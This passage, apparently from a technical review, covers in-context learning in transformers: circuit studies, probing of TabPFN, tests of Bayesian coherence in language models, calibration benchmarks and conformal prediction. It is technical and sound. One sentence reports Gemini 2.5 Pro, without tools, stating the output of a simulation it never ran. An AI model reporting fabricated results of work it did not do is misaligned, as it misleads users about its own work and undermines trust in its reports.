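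The proof of the attention part assumes that weights are fitted to the data at hand, which limits its use here because an in-context learner keeps all its weights frozen. One version of the proof keeps the attention weights fixed and trains the readout on the dataset with a ridge penalty. In the other, gradient descent trains the attention weights too, under conditions in which the network behaves almost linearly in its weights. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that a frozen linear attention layer computes a kernel smoother, which is a similarity-weighted sum of the outcomes.

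The smoother lacks the factor (K + λI)⁻¹, which rescales the prediction according to the data. In the numerical example, the frozen layer multiplies 114 by a constant 1/15 and returns 7.6, while ridge regression divides 114 by 14.25, a number computed from the x values. If every x and y doubles, ridge regression divides by 56.25 instead and its slope hardly changes, while the frozen layer's slope quadruples. Further layers can make up for the missing factor by taking more steps, but only if the steps converge.

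Yao and colleagues describe the proposition as expository because it combines known results. They also list what it leaves out, including nonlinear readouts and losses other than squared error. With several nonlinear layers, the exact identities become local approximations. The proposition is therefore best read as a guide to which classical methods resemble attention. It does not identify the procedure that any trained model uses.

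### Two mechanisms learned from the same kind of data

Regression experiments compare a network with statistical methods chosen in advance. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the computation itself, in a setting small enough to analyze in detail. They used Markov chains, processes that move between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They drew K chains with ten states each, kept them fixed, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from those chains.

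A network can solve this problem in two ways. It can generalize by counting transitions in the prompt. In the sequence A B A C A B A, state A led to B twice and to C once, so the estimate for the next state is two thirds B and one third C. Or it can memorize the K chains, work out which one produced the prompt, and use the stored probabilities. Memorizing works with a shorter prompt, but it fails on chains outside the training set.

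The number of training chains largely determined which solution the networks learned. Below about 94 chains, they memorized. Above that number, they abruptly learned to count transitions, but many switched to memorizing with longer training. During the switch, the training loss kept falling while predictions on new chains got worse. By extrapolation, the researchers estimate that the switch no longer happens above about 7,000 chains.

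To find the mechanisms, Gibson and colleagues cut the connections between the network's components one at a time, replacing each signal with its average over a batch, and measured how much the output changed. In the generalizing networks, the first attention layer copies the previous state into each position. The second layer attends to earlier positions whose previous state matches the current state and averages the states at those positions, completing a circuit known as an induction head.

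The memorizing networks instead encode each pair of neighbouring states, average the codes over the whole prompt into a single "task vector", and decode this vector into transition probabilities. To confirm the vector's role, the researchers took it from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another. The network then predicted with the first chain's transition probabilities.

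Of the two mechanisms, only computing transition frequencies gives estimates that approach the true probabilities for any chain as the prompt grows. In a prompt of 256 steps, each of ten states appears roughly 25 times, so an estimated probability of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.09. A network that relies on memorized answers chooses among stored probabilities however long the prompt is, so its estimates for a new chain may not approach the true values.

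Chance partly determined which mechanism formed. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Some developed the induction head early, and others still had not after 50,000 iterations. Slowing the learning of the generalizing circuit roughly doubled the threshold of 94, and speeding up memorization by giving the network the identity of the chain raised it tenfold. The researchers conclude that the threshold reflects a race between two circuits during training. A claim that a training recipe produces a particular algorithm may therefore be true of only some runs.

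The study also found that two circuits can implement the same procedure. When the task vector was large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities and the training chains were diverse enough, a network with no induction head also learned to approximate the transition frequencies. An observer could not tell from the outputs alone which circuit had produced them.

### Probes and interventions in TabPFN

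Nobody can list every connection in a large model, so researchers often begin with probes, which are small models trained to predict some quantity from the network's internal activations. Akyürek and colleagues used probes to look for two intermediate results of linear regression. They could recover the vector of sums Σ xᵢyᵢ from about layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients from about layer 12, the same order as in a textbook calculation. As a control, they probed a network trained with the same coefficients in every prompt, which had nothing to infer. The probes recovered the sums much less well from that network.

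A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a quantity, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also be reading something correlated with the quantity. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) encountered this problem in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, where they generated datasets from z = αx + βy with different coefficients and trained probes to read α and β from the activations of TabPFN version 2.

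The probes failed when the researchers gave TabPFN each dataset separately and pooled the activations, but succeeded when they merged all the datasets into one table with an extra column identifying the coefficient pair. The researchers conclude that the successful probes probably worked by identifying which dataset a row came from, which was enough to determine the coefficients. If so, TabPFN does not store slopes in any common format across datasets that would let a user read one out and attach a standard error to it.

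Their other probes recovered the product a·b in the middle layers when the target was a·b + c, and the final answer as early as layer 5. They interpret this as evidence that the network computes the answer step by step. Confirming this would require an intervention, such as changing the stored product and checking that the prediction changes by the same amount.

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of intervention on TabPFN-2.5, whose regression model has 18 layers with three attention heads each. Ablation disables a component and measures the change in the prediction. Patching runs the network on a corrupted input, restores one component's activation from a clean run, and measures how much of the original prediction returns.

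Attention patterns alone can be misleading. In the first layer, two heads focused equally sharply on a few features, but disabling one shifted predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, while disabling the other had almost no effect. The important head's effect also depended on the data, peaking in the first layer for a target with three features and in the second-to-last layer for a target with fifty. On the fifty-feature data, some patches pushed the prediction further from the clean value instead of restoring it.

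These experiments covered two synthetic datasets, which the researchers say is too few to establish general properties of the model. The experiments also examined only the attention between features. TabPFN combines information from different observations through separate attention between rows, so the study did not examine the part of the network most like an estimator.

In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) compared six tabular models, including versions of TabPFN and TabICL, on 49 small classification tasks. They trained a separate output module for each layer and found that even early layers supported good predictions. The models' own output modules performed poorly until they were applied to much later layers. Many layers seemed to do similar work, and a small model that applied a single layer repeatedly performed about as well as a six-layer model that had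 five times as many parameters.

Repeated refinement is consistent with gradient descent, but also with many other iterative methods. It makes ablation harder to interpret too, because later layers can compensate for a missing one. A small effect from removing a component therefore does not prove that the component is unimportant.

### From a mechanism to a guarantee

Suppose an investigation concludes that a trained network computes ridge regression. How useful this is depends on how the investigators measured the match. If the network's estimate never differs from the ridge estimate by more than δ, a user can centre the ridge interval on the network's estimate and widen it by δ on each side. The resulting interval has at least the coverage of the original for every task.

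An average match gives a much weaker guarantee. If the mean squared difference is 0.01, the two estimates can differ by more than 0.5 on at most 4% of datasets. Widening a 95% interval by 0.5 on each side then guarantees only 91% coverage, and only on average over the datasets used in the comparison. Behavioural studies, such as the one by Akyürek and colleagues, report averages of this kind.

Even perfect agreement in tests can mislead if the tests are too similar. When the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, a single gradient step with η = 3/14.25 gives exactly the ridge estimate with λ = 0.25 for every possible set of outcomes, so no number of tests with those inputs could tell the two methods apart. With inputs 2, 4 and 6 and doubled outcomes, ridge regression gives a slope of 2.03 and the gradient step gives 8.0. Interventions help to separate such candidates, but researchers also perform them on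 particular inputs. The role of TabPFN's attention head shifts between datasets, so a causal finding on one dataset may not carry over to the next.

These difficulties disappear for a single linear attention layer, because its weights can be multiplied out into a formula that holds for any input. Bai and colleagues' theorem has the required worst-case form for deeper networks, but it applies to weights that they constructed by hand. Certifying a trained network this way would require a similar bound for its own weights and a range of data on which the bound holds. The network would then also have the limitations of the method it approximates, such as ridge regression's low coverage at slopes far from zero.

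## Testing whether the procedure is Bayesian

Bayesian predictors obey exact rules, so a tester can use a network's outputs alone to check whether it behaves like one, even when nobody can extract a formula from the network. The network has a single, well-defined posterior, from which an analyst could derive credible intervals, if and only if it obeys these rules.

### The claim of implicit Bayesian inference

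In 2021 Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma proposed that in-context learning in language models is implicit Bayesian inference. This is the latent-concept account from the Stanford AI Lab post described earlier. In a formula, the model averages its predictions over the concepts that the prompt leaves plausible:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The account assumes that each document and each prompt has one concept, and that the model fits the distribution of its training text exactly. The formula then follows from the rules of probability.

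Showing that the posterior settles on the right concept is harder, because prompts do not look like training text. In training text, a sentence about American football rarely follows one about Finnish company revenue, and each such jump adds noise to the inference. Xie and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that the prediction becomes correct as examples accumulate if the evidence separating the right concept from the others outweighs this noise. They also trained transformers and an older type of network on synthetic text with latent concepts, and both learned in context.

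The assumption of an exact fit does not hold in practice, because a language model only approximates the distribution of its training text, just as a PFN only approximates the posterior predictive distribution (PPD). Whether a given model is Bayesian therefore has to be tested empirically.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a drug trial to show why it matters whether the procedure is Bayesian. A drug company has results for 50 of the trial's 100 patients and asks a language model to simulate the other 50 many times, to decide whether to stop early. If the model is coherent, the spread of the simulated results reflects the uncertainty that remains after the first 50 patients. With an incoherent model, the conclusion can depend on the order in which the model generates the patients, although the trial's design makes that order irrelevant.

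### Exchangeability and the martingale property

A sequence of observations is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability. In the coin example with a uniform prior, every sequence of 7 heads and 3 tails has probability 1/1320. Every Bayesian model that treats observations as independent given the task has this property, because it multiplies one factor per observation and the order of multiplication does not matter.

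The converse also holds. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Can Naturally Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds on a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. If a model's predictions define an infinite exchangeable sequence, then there is a latent parameter and a prior that would produce exactly those predictions, so the model has a posterior even if nobody wrote down a prior.

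Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which is easier to test: today's prediction must equal the expected value of the prediction after one more observation. To derive it from Bayes' rule, let D be the data so far, t the task and z the next observation. The updated posterior is

p(t | D, z) = p(z | t) p(t | D) / p(z | D)

Now average the updated prediction over the possible values of z, weighting each by its predicted probability. The factor p(z | D) cancels, which leaves

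Σ p(z | D) p(y | D, z) = Σ ∫ p(y | t) p(z | t) p(t | D) dt = ∫ p(y | t) p(t | D) dt = p(y | D)

where the sums run over z and the middle step uses the fact that the probabilities p(z | t) add up to 1. After 7 heads in ten tosses, the predicted probability of heads is 2/3. It rises to 9/13 if the next toss is heads and falls to 8/13 if it is tails, and

(2/3)(9/13) + (1/3)(8/13) = 2/3

A predictor whose output doesn't depend on the order of its context can still fail this check. Suppose a predictor uses only the counts, and gives heads a probability of 2/3 after 7 heads in 10 tosses, 0.75 after 8 in 11 and 0.60 after 7 in 11. If the 11th toss is sampled from the predictor's own output, the expected next prediction is 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.70. The predicted probability of heads therefore rises on average, from 0.67 to 0.70, although the sampled toss contains no new information about the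 coin. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

Passing the check does not make a predictor Bayesian either. Suppose a rule moves its probability of heads a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Under its own predictions the expected movement is zero, so it has the martingale property. But its prediction depends on the order of the tosses. Starting from 0.5, heads followed by tails takes it to 0.495, and tails followed by heads takes it to 0.505. If the rule is repeatedly updated on tosses simulated from its own predictions, its probability of heads converges to 0 or 1, as if every coin always landed on the same side.

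### Tests on language models

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old. The prompts contained coin tosses, draws from a normal distribution, or short descriptions of patients with and without a symptom and a disease, along with a statement that the observations were independent. In the numerical experiments, each model continued each dataset 200 times, and the researchers computed three statistics from the continuations:

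- The average of the first half of a continuation minus the average of the second half, which should be near zero.
- Whether a generated value is more strongly related to the next value than to later ones. In an exchangeable sequence, all pairs are equally related.
- The spread of the estimates across continuations, which should shrink with more data at the rate of a Bayesian posterior.

For the first two, they checked whether the result lay within the 95% range for a reference Bayesian model.

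With 50 observed coin tosses and continuations of 25, most models stayed within the range. GPT-4 was the main exception, at heads probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. Violations were more frequent with continuations of 100 tosses. On 100 observations from a normal distribution with mean −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient descriptions. The spread of the estimates shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

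Some of the failures on long continuations may occur because the model loses track of the task. If it has a 1% chance of doing so at each step, 63% of 100-step continuations will contain at least one such slip. Falck and colleagues therefore discarded outlying continuations and emphasized short ones. A mismatched prior is a less convincing explanation. With 50 tosses, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favours tails changed the reference range by only about 0.0001, so a clear failure is evidence that the model is not Bayesian under any reasonable prior.

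The second statistic matters most for uncertainty estimates, because the posterior variance equals the covariance between two future observations. In the coin example this covariance is (8/12)(9/13) − (8/12)², or about 0.017, which is the epistemic variance found earlier. An error of 0.01 in (8/12)(9/13) would change the variance by more than half but hardly affect any single prediction. Falck and colleagues point out that the tolerable error shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of observations n grows.

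Later tests used newer models in a different setting. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, keeping earlier answers in the context. In an example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the list with a few answers drawn independently from the model reduced the drift, and so did fine-tuning the model to match its own later predictions.

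The stable probabilities were not always accurate or well calibrated. On one benchmark of common-sense questions, Llama was 78% accurate when it was asked once but 50% accurate when the researchers used its repeated answers. With five starting answers, its accuracy returned to 78%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.20, compared with 0.11 when it was asked once. Fine-tuning combined with starting answers reduced the gap to 0.07. Kim and colleagues conclude that coherence does not guarantee calibration. Their models also read their own answers instead of outside data, so the levelling-off does not contradict the earlier failures on datasets.

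Models seem to become more Bayesian as they become more capable. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that, across five families of pretrained models, larger and more capable models updated more consistently with the theorem. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a larger effect from letting models reason in writing before answering. Their prompts described invented protein classes and laboratory measurements, gave the prior and all the relevant probabilities, and asked for the posterior after up to six experiments. Without reasoning, all five models tested diverged substantially from the exact posterior. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close.

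When the posterior had no closed form, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation, but without tools it sometimes reported the output of a simulation it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

These models carried out an explicit Bayesian calculation from a stated prior, which an analyst can read and check, so the results are weak evidence about the implicit procedure that a model applies to a bare list of examples. Coherence was also mostly confined to a single conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked for the probabilities of related future events and looked for contradictions, such as probabilities of exclusive outcomes that add up to more than 1. When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the scenarios contained a contradiction for nearly every combination of model and probability rule.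 Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one.

### Bayesian with respect to which prior?

A network trained on a limited set of tasks can be Bayesian under either of two priors. A memorizing predictor's prior includes only the tasks seen in training, while a generalizing predictor's prior is the wider distribution from which the developer drew them. Suppose training included only the slopes 1.5 and 2.3, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. For the prompt with three observations and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the memorizing predictor puts 99.8% of its weight on 2.3 and predicts 9.2 at x = 4. Its posterior standard deviation for the slope is 0.04. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which predicts 8.0 and has a posterior standard deviation of 0.13 for the slope. Both are exactly Bayesian and would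 pass every coherence test, but if the true slope is 2, the memorizing predictor is wrong despite its small posterior standard deviation.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a transformer learns the memorizing predictor or ridge regression. The researchers drew collections of regression tasks with eight inputs, ranging from a handful of tasks to millions. They trained a network on each collection and compared its predictions with those of both ideal predictors. With up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The memorizing predictor also approaches ridge regression as the number of tasks grows, but the network did so much faster.

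Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more data from the same tasks brought the network closer to the memorizing predictor, while above it, more data brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss. Raventós and colleagues call this latter behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the prior used in training. One could equally call it Bayesian for the wider prior, which the developer would have wanted. Larger networks had a higher threshold, and penalizing large weights lowered it.

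This result qualifies the earlier argument that the training prior and the loss determine what a perfect network computes. A real network may do better on new tasks because it has not reached that optimum. The result is also consistent with the Markov-chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues, in which networks first learned to generalize and some later switched to memorizing.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both patterns arise because training trades off how well a strategy fits the data against how complex it is. Memorizing thousands of tasks takes a complex network, so networks first adopt the simpler generalizing strategy. As training data accumulate, the better fit of memorizing matters more and can eventually outweigh its complexity. A formula with three fitted parameters predicted the networks' outputs almost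 perfectly throughout training in three settings: drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. It also predicted that the time before a network switches to memorizing grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

In this formula, a network's output is a weighted average of the two predictors, with weights that depend on its training. Such a mixture generally breaks the martingale property because the weights do not respond to the prompt. One example gives equal weights to the uniform-prior coin predictor and one that has memorized coins with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, this mixture predicts heads with probability 0.732, but its expected prediction after another toss is 0.734. A network that mixes two strategies may therefore be slightly incoherent even if each strategy is exactly Bayesian.

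### Behaviour outside the training distribution

A low loss on familiar tasks cannot settle whether a network performs Bayesian inference, since a different procedure could give nearly the same predictions there. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, make this point with transformers that output both a mean and a standard deviation for the next outcome. The training loss was

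log s + (y − m)² / 2s²

where m is the predicted mean and s the predicted standard deviation. The best possible s² is the sum of the epistemic and aleatoric variances. When there are fewer examples than inputs, the examples alone cannot determine this sum, and a near-optimal network has to use information about the task distribution.

On tasks from the training distribution, the networks came close to the Bayesian optimum for both outputs. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained network's average loss can exceed that of the best transformer of the same design. The bound shrinks with the square root of the total number of training examples divided by the number of earlier examples the model can see at once, so training on four times as many tasks halves it. Like the bounds discussed earlier, it applies to the average over familiar tasks.

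When Liu and colleagues changed the task distribution, the networks did not necessarily follow the Bayesian predictor for the original prior. If no training task had noise with a standard deviation above 1, an exact Bayesian predictor can never estimate the noise to be above 1, whatever the data. Departing from the Bayesian predictor can therefore help or hurt. With enough variety in training, the networks still predicted means and standard deviations reasonably well under moderate shifts, but a user could no longer infer their behaviour from the prior.

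Experiments in *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) suggest the opposite. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences of symbols, drawing new parameters for every sequence, and computed the exact Bayesian predictor for the same family of sequences and prior. They used this predictor to forecast how the transformers would behave in unfamiliar conditions. In one family, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of parts, and each part follows its own Markov chain. For one test, they shuffled the symbol labels so that the pairing learned in training no longer applied. For another, they replaced the transition probabilities partway through a sequence.

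| Test | Bayesian value (bits) | Transformer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Total saved by a prior with only two possible coins, over 256 tosses | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Loss per symbol remaining after a shuffle, less predictable source | 1.039 | 1.040 |
| Loss per symbol remaining after a shuffle, more predictable source | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Extra loss per symbol after both chains change | 0.345 | 0.350 |

The shuffling test is the most informative because the Bayesian predictor does badly in it. The predictor's prior rules out the shuffled pairing, so it still loses more than 2 bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols, and the transformer loses almost the same amount. We would not expect this mistake from a network that had learned only a good general-purpose method.

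The match depended on network size. When the pairing changed from one sequence to the next, two-layer networks did about as well as a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training came within about 0.002 bits of the full Bayesian predictor after 1,024 symbols. These are averages in small artificial worlds, and agreement under these changes does not imply agreement under the shifts that Liu and colleagues studied.

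### Whether approximate coherence is enough

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable but argue that the violations may matter little. They measure the effect by the expected extra log loss compared with a Bayesian predictor, which equals the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences at each step. When the order of the examples is irrelevant, they use the ensemble identity given earlier, with orders of the same data in place of networks. Under this identity, the average extra loss for a single order equals the extra loss of the averaged prediction plus the gain from averaging.

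After 256 tosses of a coin, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B, after the researchers mixed in 1% of a uniform guess. With few observations, the models were closer to a Bayesian predictor than to the observed frequencies, which give unseen symbols zero probability. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, averaging Qwen2.5-7B's predictions over 16 orders of the examples lowered the log loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212.

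This is a good defence for a forecaster scored by log loss, but a weaker one for a statistician who wants an interval, because moderate errors in a probability barely increase log loss. If the correct probability is 2/3 and the model gives 0.60 and 0.73 for two orderings of the same data, its log loss is on average only 0.014 bits above the minimum.

A rough calculation compares such errors with the posterior standard deviation. The divergence in natural-log units is about e²/2p(1 − p), where e is the error in the predicted probability p, and the posterior variance after n tosses is about p(1 − p)/n. Hence

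(e / posterior standard deviation)² ≈ 2n × divergence

At n = 256, a divergence of 0.011 bits corresponds to a typical error of about twice the posterior standard deviation. A 95% credible interval centred on the model's prediction would therefore often miss the centre of the correct interval. Averaging over orders reduced the 14B model's divergence to about 0.001 bits, or an error of 0.6 posterior standard deviations. Order effects largely average out in this experiment, but the user has to do the averaging.

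Averaging over different orders of the examples makes sense only when the order carries no information. Chlon and colleagues traced much of the order effect to positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence. Resetting these encodings at the start of every example cut the variation between orders 21-fold in a task resembling coin flips and slightly increased log loss. In a task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

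Small transformers trained without position signals gave the same predictions, up to rounding error, for every order of the examples. Ye and colleagues compared several ways of making a transformer treat its examples symmetrically, and restricting which tokens can attend to each other worked best. Chlon and colleagues call identical predictions for every order exact exchangeability, but the coin predictor that uses only counts shows that this claim is too strong. The predictions of a network that ignores order could still drift when it reads its own simulated data, so it needs a separate test of the martingale property.

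## Calibration and coverage of predictions

A coherent predictor can still make inaccurate predictions, and detecting this requires comparing them with real outcomes. The coin predictor with a Beta(50, 50) prior follows Bayes' rule exactly, but after ten tosses of a heavily biased coin its predicted probabilities are far from the observed frequencies.

### Calibration error

Let q be the probability that a network gives to an event, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The network is calibrated if

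P(Y = 1 | q = p) = p for every value p

With several classes, testers usually compare the network's confidence, the probability it gives to its top class, with how often that class is correct.

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

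Here is an example with 100 predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.030 |

The ECE is 0.076, but part of this could be chance. On 100 predictions like these, even a perfectly calibrated network would have an average ECE of about 0.05, because the share of correct predictions in each bin fluctuates. On 10,000 predictions, the average would be about 0.005.

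Predictions can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be uninformative. For example, a network that predicts the average risk of a disease for every patient is calibrated but doesn't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Log loss and the Brier score (the mean squared difference between probabilities and outcomes) measure both calibration and informativeness, so benchmarks usually report one of them alongside the ECE.

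### Why log loss gives calibration only on average

A network that outputs the exact posterior predictive distribution (PPD) is calibrated over tasks from the training prior. Among all simulated rounds in which it gives an event probability p, the event happens in a fraction p of them.

However, the rounds mix different tasks. Some of the coins that gave 7 heads in ten tosses have θ = 0.5 and others have θ = 0.9, so their next toss comes up heads 50% or 90% of the time. The prediction of 0.667 matches only the average over all such coins.

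Errors in two groups of tasks can therefore cancel. Suppose a network outputs 0.7 in 1,000 cases from each of two groups, and the event happens in 80% of cases in the first group and 60% in the second. The ECE is zero overall and 0.1 within each group. But outputting 0.8 for the first group and 0.6 for the second would lower the average log loss by 0.024, so training favors separating the groups if the context or the query reveals which group a task belongs to. The benefit is smaller for rare groups. If the first group made up one in 1,000 simulated tasks, correcting its predictions would lower the training loss by only 0.00003.

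### Measurements on tabular foundation models

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 tabular foundation models on 160 classification and 81 regression datasets in *TabReliBench*, the largest recent benchmark. They drew at most 10,000 rows from each dataset, gave the models about half of those rows as context and tested on the rest, using five different splits. They also ran tree-based methods and a conventional neural network for comparison.

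In classification, all but one of the foundation models had a better average rank for calibration error than every comparison method. In regression, the foundation models' 90% prediction intervals typically contained close to 90% of outcomes without any correction, and they were narrower than those of the older methods. Boosted trees (XGBoost) produced the widest intervals, but these contained far fewer than 90% of outcomes.

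No model was best on every measure. In classification, LimiX-2 ranked first for accuracy, TabPFN-3.5 for the Brier score and Causilo for the ECE. Averaging several predictions from the same model improved accuracy but did not consistently improve calibration.

Zhao and colleagues used about 60 properties of each dataset, such as its size and the association between features and outcome, to try to predict whether a model would be calibrated on it. The properties predicted accuracy fairly well but predicted errors in coverage poorly. A regression model could also predict outcomes accurately and still have poor coverage. Users therefore need to check calibration on held-out data from the same dataset.

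Expected calibration error (ECE) varies by model. *TabTune* (2025), which describes a software library for running these models, reports an ECE of 0.022 for TabICL on one collection of datasets and 0.028 to 0.043 for TabPFN version 2 across several collections. Amazon's first Mitra model had an ECE above 0.19. Its Brier score was above 0.52, which is worse than assigning two classes equal probability would give, so the library's set-up may have caused the poor results. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, reduced Mitra's ECE to between 0.03 and 0.05 but made TabICL's much worse on one collection.

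Calibration has also been good on data unlike the simulated tables. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) tests TabPFN on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another network computes from non-tabular inputs. TabPFN had the best average rank for both log loss and ECE, while logistic regression was slightly more accurate. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by one constant chosen on labelled data, lowered the other methods' ECE to the level of unscaled TabPFN. TabPFN with temperature scaling had the lowest ECE.

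### Language models and label bias

Language models often give certain answers too much probability whatever the question, a problem known as label bias. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) showed that GPT-3 was biased towards labels that were frequent in the prompt, appeared near its end, or were common in ordinary text. The proposed correction divides each label's probability by its probability for an empty input such as "N/A", then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model that labels reviews "positive" or "negative" gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for the empty input and 0.6 for a real review. Division gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "negative". After rescaling, the probability of "positive" is 0.39, so the predicted label changes to "negative".

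The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. It removes a bias toward certain labels that is common to all queries, but a model without this bias can still be overconfident.

*A Study on the Calibration of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that adding examples to the prompt first worsened calibration and then improved it, with the largest errors when examples were few. These experiments used models that are now several generations old. Kim and colleagues tested the newer Llama-3.1-8B on common-sense questions asked once and found a gap of 0.11 between confidence and accuracy. That is several times the ECE of the better tabular models, though on a very different kind of task.

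### Conformal prediction in five steps

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed coverage, using labelled data that the model has not seen. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows with an in-context learner:

1. Set aside n labelled cases for calibration and use the other labelled cases as context.
2. Let the network predict the outcome of each calibration case.
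3. Compute the absolute residuals, which are the distances between predictions and outcomes, and sort them.
4. For a target coverage of 1 − α, find the k-th smallest residual, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
5. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus that residual.

With 19 calibration cases and a 90% target, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the sorted residuals are

0.03, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24, 0.28, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.47, 0.53, 0.58, 0.66, 0.71, 0.83, 0.95, 1.12, 1.60

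The 18th smallest is 1.12. If the network predicts 8.0 for the new case, the interval runs from 6.88 to 9.12. This is a prediction interval for the next outcome. An interval for the regression line needs other methods.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. This holds when all the cases are drawn at random from one population, but it may fail when the new case is a patient from a different hospital or a later year.

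To see why the guarantee holds, add the new case's residual to the other 19. By exchangeability, each of the 20 positions in the sorted list is equally likely for the new residual. The interval contains the outcome if the new residual is among the 18 smallest, which has probability 18/20 = 90%. (Ties can only raise the coverage.)

The guarantee holds even if the network is badly trained, its prior is wrong and its procedure is unknown, as long as it treats the calibration cases and the new case alike. A network that always predicted zero would also get 90% coverage, but with very wide intervals. The guarantee also applies to a single fixed task, unlike one that averages over the training prior.

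The coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and over the inputs of new cases. With 19 residuals, there is an 8% chance of drawing a calibration set whose interval covers fewer than 80% of future outcomes, though a larger calibration set makes this less likely. Coverage may also be too low for some kinds of input and too high for others.

The method also needs a minimum number of calibration cases. With eight cases and a 90% target, k would be 9, but there are only eight residuals, so the interval is infinitely long.

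### Full conformal prediction without refitting

Setting cases aside for calibration leaves fewer for the context. Full conformal prediction avoids this by using all the labelled cases for both context and calibration. For each of many candidate values z of the unknown outcome, it adds the new case to the dataset with z as its outcome, refits the model, and computes the residuals of all n + 1 cases. It keeps z if the new case's residual is not unusually large compared with the others.

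Take the prompt with three observations, (1, 2.1), (2, 3.9) and (3, 6.2), and a new case at x = 4. With four residuals, dropping z whenever its own residual is the largest gives 75% coverage. Using a least-squares line through the origin as the model:

| Candidate z | Slope after refitting | Residuals of the three observations | Residual of z | Keep z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.02 | 0.08, 0.13, 0.15 | 0.07 | Yes |
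| 9 | 2.15 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.25 | 0.40 | Yes (tie) |
| 10 | 2.28 | 0.18, 0.67, 0.65 | 0.87 | No |

Going through all candidates gives the interval from 6.75 to 9.00.

For most models this takes too much computation, because every candidate requires a new fit. An in-context learner needs no refitting because the user can add z to the input and run the network again, which returns predictions for all n + 1 cases in one pass.

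Huang, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *From predictions to confidence intervals*, tested this idea with small linear-attention transformers trained on simulated, noisy linear regression tasks. For each new case, they tried a grid of candidate outcomes that extended past the observed range by a quarter of its width on each side. Their benchmark was full conformal prediction with ridge regression, which is close to the ideal predictor for these tasks. They also ran split conformal prediction with ridge regression.

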